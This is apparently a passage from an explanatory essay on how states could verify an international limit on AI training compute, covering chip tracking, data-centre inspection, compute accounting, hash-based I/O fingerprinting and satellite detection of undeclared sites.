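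The treaty set equal limits on the total battleship tonnage of Britain and the United States, and allowed Japan about 60 percent as much and France and Italy about a third each. It did not provide for inspectors, but battleships took years to build and were hard to hide.

Japan's acceptance of a lower naval limit is some evidence against Salib's view that China would never agree to second place. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, the competition shifted to cruisers and other ships, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. An unequal limit on AI might likewise hold for several years without settling the rivalry.

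Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. Governments feel little of the expense of AI because private investors, who hope to make a profit, pay for most data centres. Taxpayers, by contrast, paid for battleships, which earned nothing. A collapse in AI investment could make companies readier to accept a limit, though it might also persuade governments to subsidise them as strategic industries. Danger could eventually matter more than money. Leicht thinks an AI arms race might end when it starts to harm the leading countries, and a series of attacks by their own AI agents could be such a harm.

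### Counting the chips

Battleships were easy to count, and the large collections of chips that train frontier models are the nearest equivalent in AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of verifying an agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and checking that declared ones are used within the rules.

An inventory would start with each country declaring its chips and where they are. Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales records, then follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. They would need to watch only a few companies, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

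A chip could also help confirm its own location. Several servers in known places would send it a coded question and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is within about 150 kilometres of that server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers a software version feasible soon and cites an estimate that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

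Chips that companies already own are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner also doesn't show where the chip is.

### Inspecting a data centre

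At a declared site, inspectors would count the chips and then make sure none left or arrived unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of gates and fences as highly feasible within two years. The START nuclear arms treaty used the same method at missile factories. Cameras inside could show whether anyone was moving or modifying chips.

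A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not be confident about what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The draft compares this to American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without a government meat inspector present.

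These measurements show how heavily chips are used but only hint at what they are computing. The same chips can run a model for customers by day and train a new one at night. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only when operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. More detailed checks would be more reliable but could expose trade secrets.

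### Checking records of computing use

Records can show whether a developer has exceeded a limit on training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on enforcing American export controls, calculates the total operations performed by multiplying the number of chips, each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the customer used, and the time in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 60 days, perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the EU's threshold for the most capable models.

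Cloud companies already keep most of this information for billing, and under the paper's proposal they would report it twice a year. A customer could still divide the job among three providers, each of which would see only about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so providers would have to combine their records. A developer with its own data centre could falsify its records.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to catch false records without showing inspectors the secrets behind them. It would work in four steps:

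1. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes a "hash" of the data that passes through. This short code works like a fingerprint. It changes if the data change, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the developer keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. The developer must send the matching data to a secure computing facility.
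4. Computers there repeat the declared work and check that it produces the same output. The inspectors learn the result without seeing the model or the data.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Each side can monitor the parts of the device it does not trust, so the two countries would not need to agree on a chip that both considered safe.

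The authors have not built the device, though they think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. It is designed to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, but does not directly prevent the work. Guards would still have to keep anyone from carrying results out on a disk. Repeating AI computations exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question.

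### Data centres that nobody declares

None of these methods would work at a secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of at least 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out that a government could hide a site with as many as 100,000 chips.

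Whether a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals that would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed in the earlier example, a site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites could therefore be much more useful for enforcing the loosest of these limits than the strictest. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so negotiators would have to lower the limit over time, which would make it harder to enforce.

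A large secret project needs many engineers, and some of them may reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues list six largely independent ways to check an agreement. Three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. The other three use security features in chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners could go to prison.

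Governments could also combine imperfect checks to reach the 29 percent chance of detection that deterred cheating in the worked game. Two independent checks that each caught one violation in six would together catch about 31 percent of violations. The figure would be lower if the same deception could defeat both.

### How ready are the methods?

Ansari rated 20 hardware-related methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Governments could already use physical inspections, cloud companies' records and power monitoring, but chips that reliably count their own operations do not yet exist. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. Even if work began now, this method would be ready in about 2032 at the earliest. Baker and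 colleagues also expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

Better technology will not necessarily make governments accept inspection. Leicht thinks researchers have made verification more feasible, but not more acceptable to governments that closely guard their best models. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out objections based on sovereignty and how other states would respond to a state caught cheating, a problem governments never solved with North Korea.

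However, a government's response to inspection methods that protect its secrets could show why it objects. If Beijing mainly fears espionage, it should be more willing to accept a device that reveals only hashes than a foreign engineer who can examine a model. If it refuses the device too, it probably objects to outside authority or wants to keep the option of cheating. Washington would face the same choice, because Beijing would want identical devices at American data centres. A trial at one ordinary data centre in each country would expose few secrets and could begin before the two governments agreed on any limits.
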